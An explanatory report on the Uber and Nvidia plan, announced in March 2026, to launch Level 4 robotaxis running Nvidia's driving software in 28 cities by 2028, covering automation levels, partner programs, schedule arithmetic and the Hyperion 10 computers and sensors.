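# The Uber and Nvidia plan for robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028

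## What Uber and Nvidia announced

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers, with no human at the wheel once the service has fully launched. On March 16, 2026, during Nvidia's GTC developer conference in San Jose, California, the chipmaker and the ride-hailing company Uber announced a plan for a worldwide robotaxi fleet. Nvidia's software would do all the driving, and passengers would book through Uber. Service is to begin in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities across North America, Europe, Australia and Asia by 2028. As of December 2026, the planned start date is still in the future.

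The main document is Uber and Nvidia's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* (2026), a short joint press release. L4 stands for Level 4, a grade of automation in which the car needs no human backup. The cars are to use DRIVE Hyperion, a reference design of computers, sensors and networking that carmakers build into a vehicle, and Alpamayo, a family of AI models that produce a planned path and a written reason for it. In each city, the companies plan to gather driving data, then launch with a human operator in the car, and later remove the operator.

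Nvidia (2026) published its own release the same day, mostly about carmakers that are adopting Hyperion, with the Uber plan as one item among several. Nvidia adds that the cars will use its DRIVE AV driving software with a safety layer called Halos OS, and that the second launch area is the San Francisco Bay Area, which is much larger than the city. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, chief executive Jensen Huang only briefly mentions a partnership with Uber in "multiple cities", without giving a number or a date.

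Nvidia's role was the new part of the March announcement. Uber already had robotaxi partners, and Nvidia already sold chips to many of the companies that build self-driving cars. Under this plan, Nvidia also supplies the software that drives the cars, and the joint release calls this the debut of its Level 4 software on Uber. *Nvidia Becomes Uber's Full-Stack Autonomous Driving Partner* (Developments Today, 2026) reported that Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, said Uber had asked Nvidia to be its software partner in 28 cities.

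### Level 4 and driver assistance

Nvidia's driving software is already on the road in a weaker form. Axios's *Future of Mobility* (2026) reported in May that the Mercedes CLA, a compact luxury car, was the first vehicle to use the full Nvidia software, as a Level 2 driver-assistance feature. Most of the work the plan requires is getting from that feature to a robotaxi.

The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 and come from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver is still driving, both legally and in practice. SAE International explained in slides for the US road-safety regulator that the driver has to supervise the system and respond when something fails. From Level 3 up, the system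 performs the whole driving task while it is on.

A Level 3 system may still alert the driver to resume driving. *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a snowstorm. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a driver to take over, so if it meets something it cannot handle, it must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice usually means stopped somewhere safe. Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's head of automotive, told The Verge in *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that a minimum requirement for Level 4 is that a car that suddenly loses its GPS signal can still use its other sensors to find a safe point and pull over.

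A robotaxi needs to be far more reliable than a driver-assistance feature. A driver-assistance feature that makes a bad mistake once in a few hundred miles can still be useful, because an attentive driver catches the mistake. A car running the same software with nobody in the driver's seat would crash. Sales of the Mercedes system are therefore decent evidence that Nvidia can ship driving software to a major carmaker, but weak evidence of how well that software would drive on its own.

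A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a person could, while a Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature meant for one neighborhood in good weather. Operators also change these limits as they learn. After an unoccupied car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo temporarily restricted its operations in bad weather. Axios reported that public rides there were still on hold in mid-May.

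Newly Possible also points out that the levels describe features, not vehicles. This distinction helps explain "level 4-ready", a phrase Nvidia uses often. A level 4-ready car has the computers and sensors that Nvidia thinks a Level 4 system needs, but it may not have such a system installed. A carmaker can build thousands of these cars before anyone has software fit to drive them unsupervised.

A safety operator is a trained person who sits in the car during testing or early service and can take over. Uber and Nvidia use "launch" for the stage with an operator aboard, so a passenger in Los Angeles in spring 2027 could well find a human behind the wheel even if the companies had met their first date. The 2028 target is stricter because the joint release ties it to "driverless operations" in the 28 cities.

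### Who does what

The four main jobs in a robotaxi business are building the cars, writing the software that drives them, running the fleet, and operating the app people use to book and pay. Running the fleet means owning or leasing the cars, charging and cleaning them, and having staff on hand when one gets stuck.

Uber wants the last of these jobs and is happy for others to compete over the rest. It sold its own self-driving unit in 2020. *Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year* (Sriram, 2026), a Reuters report, says the Nvidia deal adds to Uber's strategy of assembling partners. It cites an earlier deal in which the carmaker Lucid supplies the vehicles and the startup Nuro supplies the software. By November 2026, Uber had more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026).

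Uber has so many partners that it is easy to credit one program with another's progress. Two recent milestones involved driving software from companies other than Nvidia. In late November, the Lucid and Nuro cars began tests in the Bay Area without a safety driver (Dobler, 2026, *Uber, Nuro und Lucid testen in der Bay Area Robotaxis ohne Sicherheitsfahrer*). On December 2, Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional, a company Hyundai owns, was carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. Cars with Nvidia hardware may also run another company's driving software. In June, Nvidia (2026) announced an Uber program in Munich that combines its Hyperion design with software from Autobrains.

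| Program on Uber | Vehicle | Driving software |
|---|---|---|
| The 28-city plan | Not named | Nvidia (DRIVE AV) |
| Bay Area, public start planned for 2027 | Lucid | Nuro |
| Las Vegas, driverless as of December 2026 | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Motional |
| Munich, announced for late 2026 | Not named as of June 2026 | Autobrains |

Under the 28-city plan, Nvidia provides the software, Uber provides the app, and unnamed "automaker partners" provide the cars. Neither company said in the joint release who would buy, run or maintain the fleet, although Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, mentioned Uber's "operating experience", which hints at some part in running it.

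### What the companies did not disclose

The companies named two launch areas but not the other 26 cities, and their joint release does not break those down by continent across the four continents planned. *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, a blog post Nvidia published six months later in September, restated the goal of 28 cities by 2028 but still did not list them.

Uber and Nvidia gave no fleet size, either overall or for any city. They also set no minimum area, hours or weather conditions for a city to count as served, which matters because a Level 4 system always works within some limits of this kind. The target as published could be met by one driverless car in each city, running on a few streets in fair weather, or by a service that covers whole metropolitan areas day and night. Nobody expects a service as small as the first, but the number of cities alone is a poor guide to how big the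 service would be.

The plan does not name a vehicle model, but the Mercedes S-Class is an obvious candidate. In January, Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz Move Forward With Planned Robotaxis* (2026) that Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Uber were working on robotaxis based on the S-Class, and in the September post Nvidia listed that car with its own Level 4 software on board. Neither March release connects the S-Class to Los Angeles or San Francisco.

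Nvidia promised robotaxis in 28 "markets" in the bullet points at the top of its release, but the word is "cities" in the body of that release and in the joint release. In business usage, a market can be a metropolitan area or a whole country. If each municipality counted separately, the Bay Area alone could supply several of the 28. Nvidia's writers probably used the two words interchangeably, but nobody can check without a list.

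The ambiguity in "by 2028" matters most. Parameter, a news site, took it to mean before 2028 begins, while Developments Today took it to mean the end of 2028. If the first two areas open in the first half of 2027, the earlier deadline would give the companies six to twelve months to add the other 26 cities, or two to four a month. The later deadline would give them 18 to 24 months, or a little more than one city a month. The later deadline therefore seems more plausible, though the companies' wording supports either.

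A later Nvidia blog post made it less clear which cars count toward the 28 cities. The March plan was for cars that run entirely on Nvidia's software. In September, Nvidia wrote that Uber was scaling its fleet of Hyperion vehicles, "with plans to reach 28 cities by 2028", and named partners such as Wayve, Nuro and Autobrains that write their own driving software. This may just be loose drafting. But if Hyperion cars with other companies' software count, the target is considerably easier to reach and would no longer test Nvidia's driving software.

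### The figure of 100,000 vehicles

Many accounts of the plan give an incorrect fleet size. MarketMinute's *Uber Shares Surge on Landmark 28-City Robotaxi Deal with Nvidia* (2026), a syndicated market commentary, says the companies will deploy 100,000 Level 4 robotaxis across 28 cities by 2028. Serrari Group's *Uber and Nvidia Announce 100,000-Robotaxi Deployment Across 28 Cities* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. Neither press release of March 16 contains the number.

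The 100,000 figure comes from an announcement five months earlier. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) reported on October 28 that Uber had set a goal to "eventually" have 100,000 autonomous vehicles that use Nvidia technology, with the expansion to start in 2027. The goal has no completion date. It is also broader than the 28-city plan, because a car with Nvidia chips and another company's driving software would count. Axios blurred the goal in May when it wrote that Nvidia and Uber would deploy 100,000 robotaxis "starting in 2027", without the "eventually".

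The mistake makes the plan look much larger than it is. Spread over 28 cities, 100,000 cars come to about 3,600 per city. Waymo's May 2026 recall of its US robotaxis for a software fix covered about 3,800 vehicles nationwide. If the merged version of the story were true, Uber and Nvidia would be building a fleet close to the size of Waymo's national fleet in each of 28 cities, within two years of their first launch.

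In August 2026, Khosrowshahi told investors that autonomous vehicles were live on Uber in 7 cities and on track for as many as 15 by the end of the year (Yildirim, 2026, *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'*). The headline of TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) also gives 15 cities, but with a still larger fleet. These figures cover Uber's robotaxi business with all its partners, so they don't measure progress toward the 28 cities in the Nvidia plan.

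### What kind of commitment this is

Uber and Nvidia wrote that they "plan to launch" the fleet, and that their phased approach "is intended to support" growth to 28 cities. News reports tended to use more definite wording. Sriram, for example, began by reporting that the companies said they "will deploy" the cars. The releases contain no order for vehicles, no minimum number of cars or rides, and no penalty for a missed date. A contract between the two companies may have such terms, but they have not announced any.

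Nvidia's release ends with a two-part legal notice. The first part labels the company's expectations as forward-looking statements, which US securities law shields from some investor lawsuits if the company attaches suitable warnings. Nvidia's warnings include changes in regulation and an unexpected loss of performance once its products are part of a larger system, both of which are real risks for a robotaxi. In the second part, Nvidia says that its statements are not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", that the timing of any feature remains at its sole discretion, and that it accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver.

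The same text closes Nvidia's June release on Hyperion and is evidently standard for the company, so it isn't a sign of private doubt about Uber. It does mean that an investor or a city that relied on the 2028 date could not legally treat the Uber release as a promise by Nvidia.

Nvidia's Wu later gave a less specific timeline than the schedule, telling The Verge in the July interview that Nvidia was trying to roll out its Level 4 service with Uber "in the next few years". The remark was offhand, and the September blog post again gave 2028 as the date, so the remark is weak evidence of a delay.

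## From the 100,000-vehicle target to the 28-city schedule

The agreement between Uber and Nvidia began in January 2025, when, according to a later Bloomberg report, Uber agreed to share some of its driving data to help Nvidia improve its AI models and car chips. (Developments Today dates such a deal to January 2026, probably by mistake.) Over the next 14 months, the two companies announced a fleet, then a car, then a schedule, and the terms changed each time.

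### October 2025: a count of vehicles

On October 28, 2025, Nvidia announced that it could support Uber in growing its autonomous fleet to 100,000 vehicles "over time, starting in 2027", according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025). The wording is loose, since supporting a fleet is a smaller undertaking than building one. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, went further in a press briefing, saying that the companies would deploy more than 100,000 robotaxis within the next few years, according to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*. The written announcement is probably the better guide, because Uber also called the figure an eventual goal.

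Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis* reported that the 100,000 vehicles included 20,000 Lucid cars that run Nuro's software. Developers such as Wayve, Pony.ai and WeRide could add their own cars. The October announcement also included Nvidia's DRIVE AV software.

The companies also agreed to build a "data factory", a joint system for sorting driving recordings and turning the useful moments into training and test material. Uber would collect more than three million hours of driving for it, and Nvidia would provide the processors, AI models and tools. They named no cities and set no deadline for the fleet or the data.

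### January 2026: a car, and a modest test

At the start of 2026, Nvidia still spoke cautiously about its own robotaxi service. Leswing reported in *Nvidia plans to test a robotaxi service in 2027 in self-driving push* that company officials planned to test a service with a partner as soon as 2027, but declined to name the partner or the place. Xinzhou Wu, the head of automotive, expected to "start with a limited availability" while Nvidia found its footing.

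Later that month, Soares wrote on Nvidia's blog that the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class would carry Nvidia's Level 4 software and that Uber would offer it to riders (*Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*). In October, Nvidia had described Mercedes-Benz only as testing future collaborations. The project now had a named car, but the partners still gave no date, city or number of cars. Mercedes-Benz has a separate S-Class robotaxi project with the Chinese developer Momenta, so an S-Class robotaxi may not use Nvidia's driving software.

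### March 2026: a count of cities

About ten weeks after the talk of limited availability, Uber and Nvidia announced 28 cities by 2028. The announcement added the two launch areas, the start in the first half of 2027, the 2028 deadline and the three phases in each city. The companies also narrowed the choice of software. In October, any developer's cars could count toward the fleet, but the March plan was for an "entirely NVIDIA software-driven" one.

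Uber and Nvidia's October target of 100,000 vehicles had no deadline. Their March target is to reach 28 cities by 2028, but it sets no number of vehicles. The companies did not withdraw the earlier goal, but nobody can work out progress toward one target from progress toward the other.

### The three phases in each city

Uber and Nvidia described three phases: data-collection vehicles, then an "operator-led launch", then driverless service. They did not say how long each phase lasts or what result would let a city move to the next. The likely conditions have to be inferred from how the technology works and what other robotaxi programs on Uber have done.

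During data collection, people drive cars fitted with sensors around the city. The companies want to use the recordings to train Alpamayo on local driving conditions, such as odd junctions, the placement of traffic lights and how boldly people cross the road. Engineers can also rebuild recorded drives as simulated scenes and test new software in them. Before the next phase, the software would need to handle the city's ordinary streets well enough for a trained person to supervise it safely. That is a fairly low bar, because the supervisor can correct mistakes as long as they are not too frequent or too sudden.

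Uber has started collecting driving data itself. In January 2026 it set up a division called AV Labs to manage driving data for its robotaxi partners, Estrada reports in *Uber Creates 'AV Labs' To Leverage Data For Future Robotaxi Routes*. It also planned to put 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with cameras, lidar and radar on roads worldwide during 2026, according to S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors*. Driving ten hours a day each, the 500 cars would need about 600 days to record three million hours.

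It's unclear how much this helps the 28-city plan. S&P Global names Avride, Waymo and WeRide among the partners that the Hyundai cars serve, and all three write their own driving software. The recordings may also transfer imperfectly between vehicles. Soares explained that Nvidia tailors DRIVE AV to each carmaker's sensor layout. An Ioniq 5 with added sensors has them in different positions than an S-Class does.

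In the operator phase, the car drives itself with passengers aboard while a trained operator watches and takes over when necessary. Each takeover marks a place where the software failed or made the operator nervous. The cars also encounter situations that recordings can't supply, because other drivers react to what the software does. This phase is also the first real test of picking up and dropping off passengers.

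Leswing describes an hour-long demonstration ride in San Francisco in December 2025, in a Mercedes CLA with Nvidia's software and a safety driver, who said the car drove itself for 90 percent of the trip. The driver took control when two buses and a Waymo were trying to pass each other between unloading trucks, then backed up and waited for the jam to clear. The ride is poor evidence of what a robotaxi will do in 2027, because one hour is a tiny sample and the CLA system is only driver assistance. But it does illustrate the gap between that system and a robotaxi service, since at one takeover an hour, 100 robotaxis working ten hours a day would need human help 1,000 times a day.

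Removing the operator is the hardest step. Takeovers that prevent a crash would have to become extremely rare, and in most situations that now lead to other takeovers, the car would have to be able to stop safely and get help from remote staff. The jam in San Francisco was not dangerous, but a driverless car could have sat in it and made it worse. A company therefore has to reduce both how often its cars crash and how often they get stuck, and a good record on one is little evidence of a good record on the other. The company also needs permission from regulators.

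A careful safety operator takes over before anyone can tell whether the car would have coped. Simulation can show what would have happened in some of those cases, but the company finds out how well the cars cope without that help only once they run driverless. It can then expand the service area and hours, or reduce them if the results are bad.

Three phases is a simplified count, as the Lucid cars with Nuro's software show. Nuro began testing them with operators in the Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, according to Faisal's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026). By April, Uber employees could book rides with an operator aboard, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Nuro received a California permit for driverless testing in May, practiced without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, and removed the operator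 on public roads in four Silicon Valley cities in late November. Driverless rides for employees come next, followed by the public launch.

That is about 11 months from the first operator tests to the first driverless ones, for a company with years of experience. In January the partners expected to launch publicly in the Bay Area later in 2026, according to PhocusWire (2026), but they now plan to do so in the first quarter of 2027.

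### The schedule as arithmetic

If Los Angeles and San Francisco open on June 30, 2027, the last day that fits the plan, 26 cities will remain. If "by 2028" means by the end of 2028, the companies will have 18 months to open them and will need about 1.4 openings a month. If it means before 2028 begins, they will have six months and will need about 4.3 a month.

In August 2026, Uber forecast that its partners would together expand from 7 cities to as many as 15 by the end of the year, or roughly 1.6 new cities a month, with many developers working in parallel. The slower version of the Nvidia schedule requires nearly the same pace from one developer's software.

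Even 1.4 cities a month is too slow, because the 2028 target is driverless service and each city opens with an operator in the car. If the operator stays for *m* months, the last city has to open *m* months before the deadline, and the required pace rises to 26 ÷ (18 − *m*) cities a month.

| Months with an operator in each city | Last city must open by | Openings needed per month |
|---|---|---|
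| 0 | End of December 2028 | 1.4 |
| 3 | End of September 2028 | 1.7 |
| 6 | End of June 2028 | 2.2 |
| 9 | End of March 2028 | 2.9 |
| 12 | End of December 2027 | 4.3 |

A year with operators would use up all the extra time the later deadline allows. Under the earlier deadline, even with only six months of operators, all 28 cities would have to open by June 30, 2027, the same day as Los Angeles. The earlier reading is therefore very hard to believe, unless operators will stay for only a few weeks.

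How long they would stay is a guess. Nuro's 11 months include testing before any passengers rode, so the period after opening could be shorter. In Las Vegas, Uber began offering Motional's cars earlier in 2026, and Broderick reported fully driverless rides there on December 2, so that program took less than a year. Later cities should also go faster than the first if the software carries over well. Six months seems a reasonable middle assumption, though perhaps generous for a developer's first driverless service.

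At six months, Los Angeles would go driverless at the end of December 2027. By then, at 2.2 openings a month, 13 other cities would already have opened with operators. Uber and Nvidia would have to hire staff, find depots and gather data in about half of the remaining cities before they had shown that the software could run without an operator in any of them. If they waited for Los Angeles to go driverless first, they would have to fit all 26 openings into the first half of 2028.

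Cities are also unlikely to open at an even pace. If only four more opened in the second half of 2027, the other 22 would have to open in 2028. That would take 1.8 openings a month with no operator period, or 3.7 a month if every city had to complete six months with operators by the end of the year.

### Since March 2026

The companies have published little about the Nvidia-driven fleet since they announced it. Nvidia covered Uber's Munich program in its June release on Hyperion but gave no update on Los Angeles or San Francisco. In its September blog post, Nvidia repeated the goal of 28 cities by 2028 but did not mention the planned start in the first half of 2027.

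The same post suggests that fewer carmakers may be set to use Nvidia's own driving software. As of October 2025, Stellantis was to build Nvidia's "full-stack AI technology" into its robotaxi platforms. By September, Nvidia listed Stellantis in a program with Wayve, which develops rival driving software. The S-Class was the only car in the post that Nvidia linked both to Uber and to its own Level 4 software.

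In November, Uber announced plans for more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That figure, which presumably covers all of Uber's partners, is about 2 percent of the 100,000-vehicle target.

Nvidia has also changed leaders. Jensen Huang, who announced the plan, has stepped down as chief executive, and finance chief Colette Kress is filling in, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). There is no sign that this has affected the Uber plan, but cars are a small part of Nvidia's business. Leswing put its sales of automotive and robotics chips at about 1 percent of revenue in late 2025, and data centers brought in about 93 percent in the latest quarter. A new chief executive could slow the robotaxi work or keep funding it without much effect on the company's results.

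As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have named any of the other 26 cities, announced a change to either date, or said that data collection or testing for this fleet has begun in Los Angeles or the Bay Area. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that data collection has not begun, because a car with sensors and a human driver can gather data without one, and Nvidia already had test cars in California.

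If no testing is reported, that will more strongly suggest a delay as the launch deadline approaches. The deadline, June 30, 2027, is just under seven months away. The first launch requires only cars with operators, and Nuro took about four months to get from its first operator tests to rides for Uber employees. At that pace, Nvidia's cars would have to start operator tests by the end of February 2027 to carry employees by the deadline, and earlier to carry the public.

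## The computers and sensors in a Hyperion vehicle

Nvidia does not build cars, so it needs carmakers to supply them before it can test its software with operators in Los Angeles. Its DRIVE Hyperion reference design gives carmakers a tested combination of parts to copy. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, describes it as a computer board, an operating system and a set of sensors, with guidance on where to mount them. Carmakers can use the sensor set as it is or adapt it.

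Changing the sensors can be expensive. Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at Nvidia in Germany, told DVN (2026), a newsletter for driving-sensor engineers, that a new sensor means collecting new data and retraining the software. A carmaker that switches to a cheaper radar could therefore spend more on data and testing than it saves on parts.

A carmaker that copies the design exactly still needs a production version of the computer, which Nvidia leaves to suppliers. Poorsartep's *NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem* lists Bosch, Magna, ZF and three others that are building control units to the design. The carmaker also has to fit the sensors into the bodywork, power and cool the computer, connect it to the brakes and steering, and test the whole car. Herrtwich called fitting the sensors into vehicles a major remaining challenge. These choices also last a long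 time. Xinzhou Wu told The Verge that Nvidia commits to supporting each generation of its car chips for 10 to 15 years.

### The Hyperion 10 specification

Hyperion 10 is the current generation. Nvidia specifies two DRIVE AGX Thor chips, 36 outward-facing sensors, an array of microphones and four cameras in the cabin.

| Sensor | Number | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior camera | 14 | Colors, signs, traffic lights, telling a cyclist from a pole | Measuring distance; darkness, glare, dirt |
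| Radar | 9 | Distance and closing speed, even in darkness, rain or fog | Fine shapes; picking out a stopped car near a sign or bridge |
| Lidar | 1 | Precise distance and shape, day or night | Colors and signal lights; heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Ultrasonic sensor | 12 | Objects within a few meters, at parking speed | Anything farther away |
| Interior camera | 4 | Passengers and the state of the cabin | Anything outside |
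| Exterior microphones | One array | Sirens and horns | Exact positions; wind and traffic noise |

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A radar does much the same with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also gives the object's speed. A camera only collects light, so software has to estimate distance from the picture. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* gives the example of a wet, dark city street, where a car with lidar and radar can detect pedestrians whom a human driver might struggle to see.

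Using several types of sensor helps because they tend to fail in different conditions, but they provide less backup than their number suggests. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar, so the car has to rely mostly on radar, which produces the least detailed picture.

Nvidia has published two different lidar counts for Hyperion 10. The specification table lists one lidar, as does Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis*, a report on the October 2025 launch. Nvidia's September 2026 blog post lists three. Three was also the number planned for Hyperion 9, which Digital Engineering 24/7's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen DRIVE Hyperion Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2022) covered and which Nvidia later cancelled, according to the Wikipedia article *Nvidia Drive*. The September post may repeat that old figure. However, it also lists 12 ultrasonic sensors, which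 matches Hyperion 10 and not the 20 planned for Hyperion 9, so Nvidia may have added lidars for robotaxis.

The single lidar on the older Hyperion 8 faces forward. If the one on Hyperion 10 does too, the car has no lidar view of a cyclist coming up from behind as a passenger opens the door. Two more lidars could cover the sides.

### What the chip figures mean

Nvidia rates each Thor chip at up to 1,000 INT8 TOPS and 2,000 FP4 TFLOPS. TOPS are trillions of operations per second, mostly multiplications and additions. INT8 means the chip does them on 8-bit whole numbers, which can take 256 values. TFLOPS are trillions of operations per second on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. FP4 numbers have four bits, so they can take at most 16 values.

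The two figures describe the same chip calculating at different levels of precision, so they can't be added together. In its safety report, Nvidia also gives 1,000 TFLOPS for 8-bit floating-point numbers and 500 for 16-bit ones. Halving the number of bits doubles the speed, but engineers then have to check that the driving model still works with the less precise numbers. These are all peak rates, which real programs rarely reach.

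The figures are for a single Thor chip, so the two chips in a Hyperion 10 car provide twice as much in total. Poorsartep's wording could suggest that the figures cover both chips together, but a developer kit that Nvidia (2025) describes has the same ratings with only one Thor.

Memory speed may limit a model that writes out its reasoning more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists a maximum of 273 gigabytes per second between Thor's memory and its processors. To produce each fragment of a word, a language model has to read nearly all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters. If each took up one byte, Thor could read them all about 27 times a second, so a car that made a new plan ten times a second would have time for fewer than three word fragments per plan.

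A model with two billion parameters would get about 14 passes. In October 2026, Nvidia announced a model of that size for Thor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, designed to run ten times a second, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The estimate of 14 is rough, since four-bit numbers would double the passes and engineers have ways to get more from each one, but other software in the car also needs the memory. It still suggests why Nvidia would want a much smaller model in the car than the ones it publishes for research.

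Hyperion 8 has two fewer exterior cameras than Hyperion 10 and a quarter of its computing power, with about 508 INT8 TOPS from two older Orin chips. At launch, Nvidia described that computing power as ample for Level 4, but it now rates Hyperion 8 only up to Level 3. Nvidia has therefore already raised its standard for a "level 4-ready" car once.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras send their images to the computer over dedicated cables, while radar and lidar data can travel over Ethernet. Herrtwich told DVN that Nvidia strongly prefers to process raw sensor data centrally, because any filtering inside a sensor discards information. Central processing also keeps the sensors simpler but puts a heavy load on the central computer.

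One Thor could probably handle that load alone. The developer kit has 18 camera inputs, enough for the 14 exterior and four interior cameras. Its image processor handles 3.5 billion pixels a second, and 14 eight-megapixel cameras at 30 frames a second would produce about 3.4 billion. Nvidia's specification table doesn't give the cameras' resolution or wiring, so these figures show only that the chip has enough capacity. To keep working if one chip fails, the car also needs each important sensor to be connected to the other chip.

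The driving software combines the sensor data into a picture of the surroundings and plans a trajectory, the car's path over the next few seconds. Separate safety software checks the plan. Control software then turns it into commands for steering, braking and acceleration. These commands contain far less data than the images, so they can go over CAN, a slower network that carmakers have long used to connect the parts of a car. The kit has four CAN links and a small separate safety processor. Engineers typically use such a processor to monitor the main chip and react if it stops responding.

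Poorsartep mentions control of braking, suspension and steering, but Nvidia's specification table lists no backup brakes, second steering motor or second power supply. In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup, because they can still push the pedal and turn the wheel if the power assistance fails. A driverless car needs another machine to do that, and the carmaker has to provide it. A car with every computer and sensor in Hyperion 10 could still be unsafe without a driver if its brakes had no backup.

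### Why Level 4 needs a second path

When a part fails, a Level 2 system can hand control back to the driver, but a Level 4 system has to keep operating until the car reaches a minimal risk condition, as Nvidia notes in its safety report. Engineers call such a system "fail-operational". At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 meters a second. If its only computer failed and the car took ten seconds to stop, it could travel well over 100 meters with nothing steering it.

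Nvidia's Ali Kani said at the October 2025 launch that if a sensor fails, a redundant system will take over so the car can stop safely, Fierce Sensors reported. If a camera fails, neighboring cameras and radar would still cover at least part of its view. If one Thor fails, the other can continue. Nvidia's specification table doesn't show whether the second Thor runs the full driving software or a simpler program that only pulls the car over. Software that needs both chips for normal driving can't run in full if one fails.

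How much a second computer helps depends on whether both can fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that a fleet has 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The fleet would have one computer failure a day. If the backup failed independently at the same rate, the chance of it failing during the one minute needed to stop would be 1 in 600,000, so the fleet would have a double failure about once in 1,600 years. But if one failure in 100 disabled both computers at once, the fleet would have a double failure every 100 days.

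Water, overheating, a bad power supply or a bug in software that runs on both Thor chips could make them fail together. Nvidia puts the two chips on a single board, which probably makes the physical causes of such a failure more likely than if the chips were in separate boxes. Suppliers can give each half of the board its own power and cooling, so a single board can still be acceptable. But having two chips is only weak evidence that the car would survive a computer failure. Better evidence would come from tests in which engineers cut the power to one chip, or to a whole side of the board, while the car is moving.

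Nvidia claims on its product page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*, that the computers and sensors stay the same from Level 2 through Level 4, with software updates unlocking the higher levels. That can be true only of a car that has the full set of hardware from the start. Se, a writer who rode in a Mercedes CLA with Kani in San Francisco, reports that the car had no lidar and relatively modest computing power. A software update would not give that car Hyperion 10's hardware. Nvidia's page also calls the computers and sensors "configurable", which fits the cars on the road better.

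### Which sensors Alpamayo uses

Nvidia's published Alpamayo models use only a small part of this equipment. They take images from up to seven cameras, half the number on the outside of a Hyperion 10 car, and use no radar or lidar data. According to Se, Alpamayo 1.5 uses four cameras by default, along with the car's recent motion and text such as route directions. Se also cites Nvidia's warning that Alpamayo is not a complete driving system and lacks critical sensor inputs and redundant safety mechanisms.

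In an overview of how a self-driving car works, Nvidia says radar adds "diversity and redundancy" both to detecting objects and to working out the car's position. Lidar adds a detailed three-dimensional view and more redundancy. Herrtwich told DVN that Level 4 driving with cameras alone is unlikely, but that many vehicles can operate well without lidar.

Radar and lidar probably matter most in the conventional software that checks the AI model's plans. If so, that software could detect a pedestrian whom the model missed in the dark. A check that used only the same cameras would tend to miss the same person. The published Alpamayo results are also limited evidence about a robotaxi, because they come from a model with fewer sensors and without the rest of the system.

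### Price, power and newer versions

Nvidia does not appear to have published a price for the Hyperion 10 hardware. Even the developer kit is priced only on request, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. The closest public figure is $2,999 for the T5000, a related Thor module for robots. Two T5000s would cost about $6,000, but that is a poor guide to the price of a car's computer, which needs automotive-grade parts and a different board. It also excludes the sensors.

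There is no published power figure for the complete set either. Nvidia rates the one-chip developer kit at 350 watts, and the T5000 uses 40 to 130 watts. Two kits at full power for ten hours would use 7 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive a typical electric car more than 20 miles. A production computer may well use less, because the kit's rating covers a whole development box, but the sensors would add to the total.

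Nvidia now markets the platform as "NVIDIA Hyperion", without "DRIVE" in the name, and still specifies two Thor chips. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a successor to Hyperion 10.

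## The companies building vehicles on Hyperion

More than a dozen companies have announced vehicles or driving programs based on Hyperion. Most use Nvidia's computers and sensors but get their driving software elsewhere. A car in the 28-city plan needs Nvidia's driving software too, which rules out nearly all of these vehicles and programs.

### Hardware and driving software

A carmaker can use a little of Nvidia's technology or a lot. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, has adopted the Thor chip for a central computer in its cars, according to Nvidia's September blog post. Other companies use more of the Hyperion design, including the sensors. In either case, a company other than Nvidia can write the software that drives the car, but carmakers that use DRIVE AV get that software from Nvidia too.

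The robotaxi version of the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV, has a Thor computer but runs Nuro's driving software. Its driverless tests in Silicon Valley are decent evidence that Thor can run a Level 4 system, but they don't show whether Nvidia's DRIVE AV software can drive at that level.

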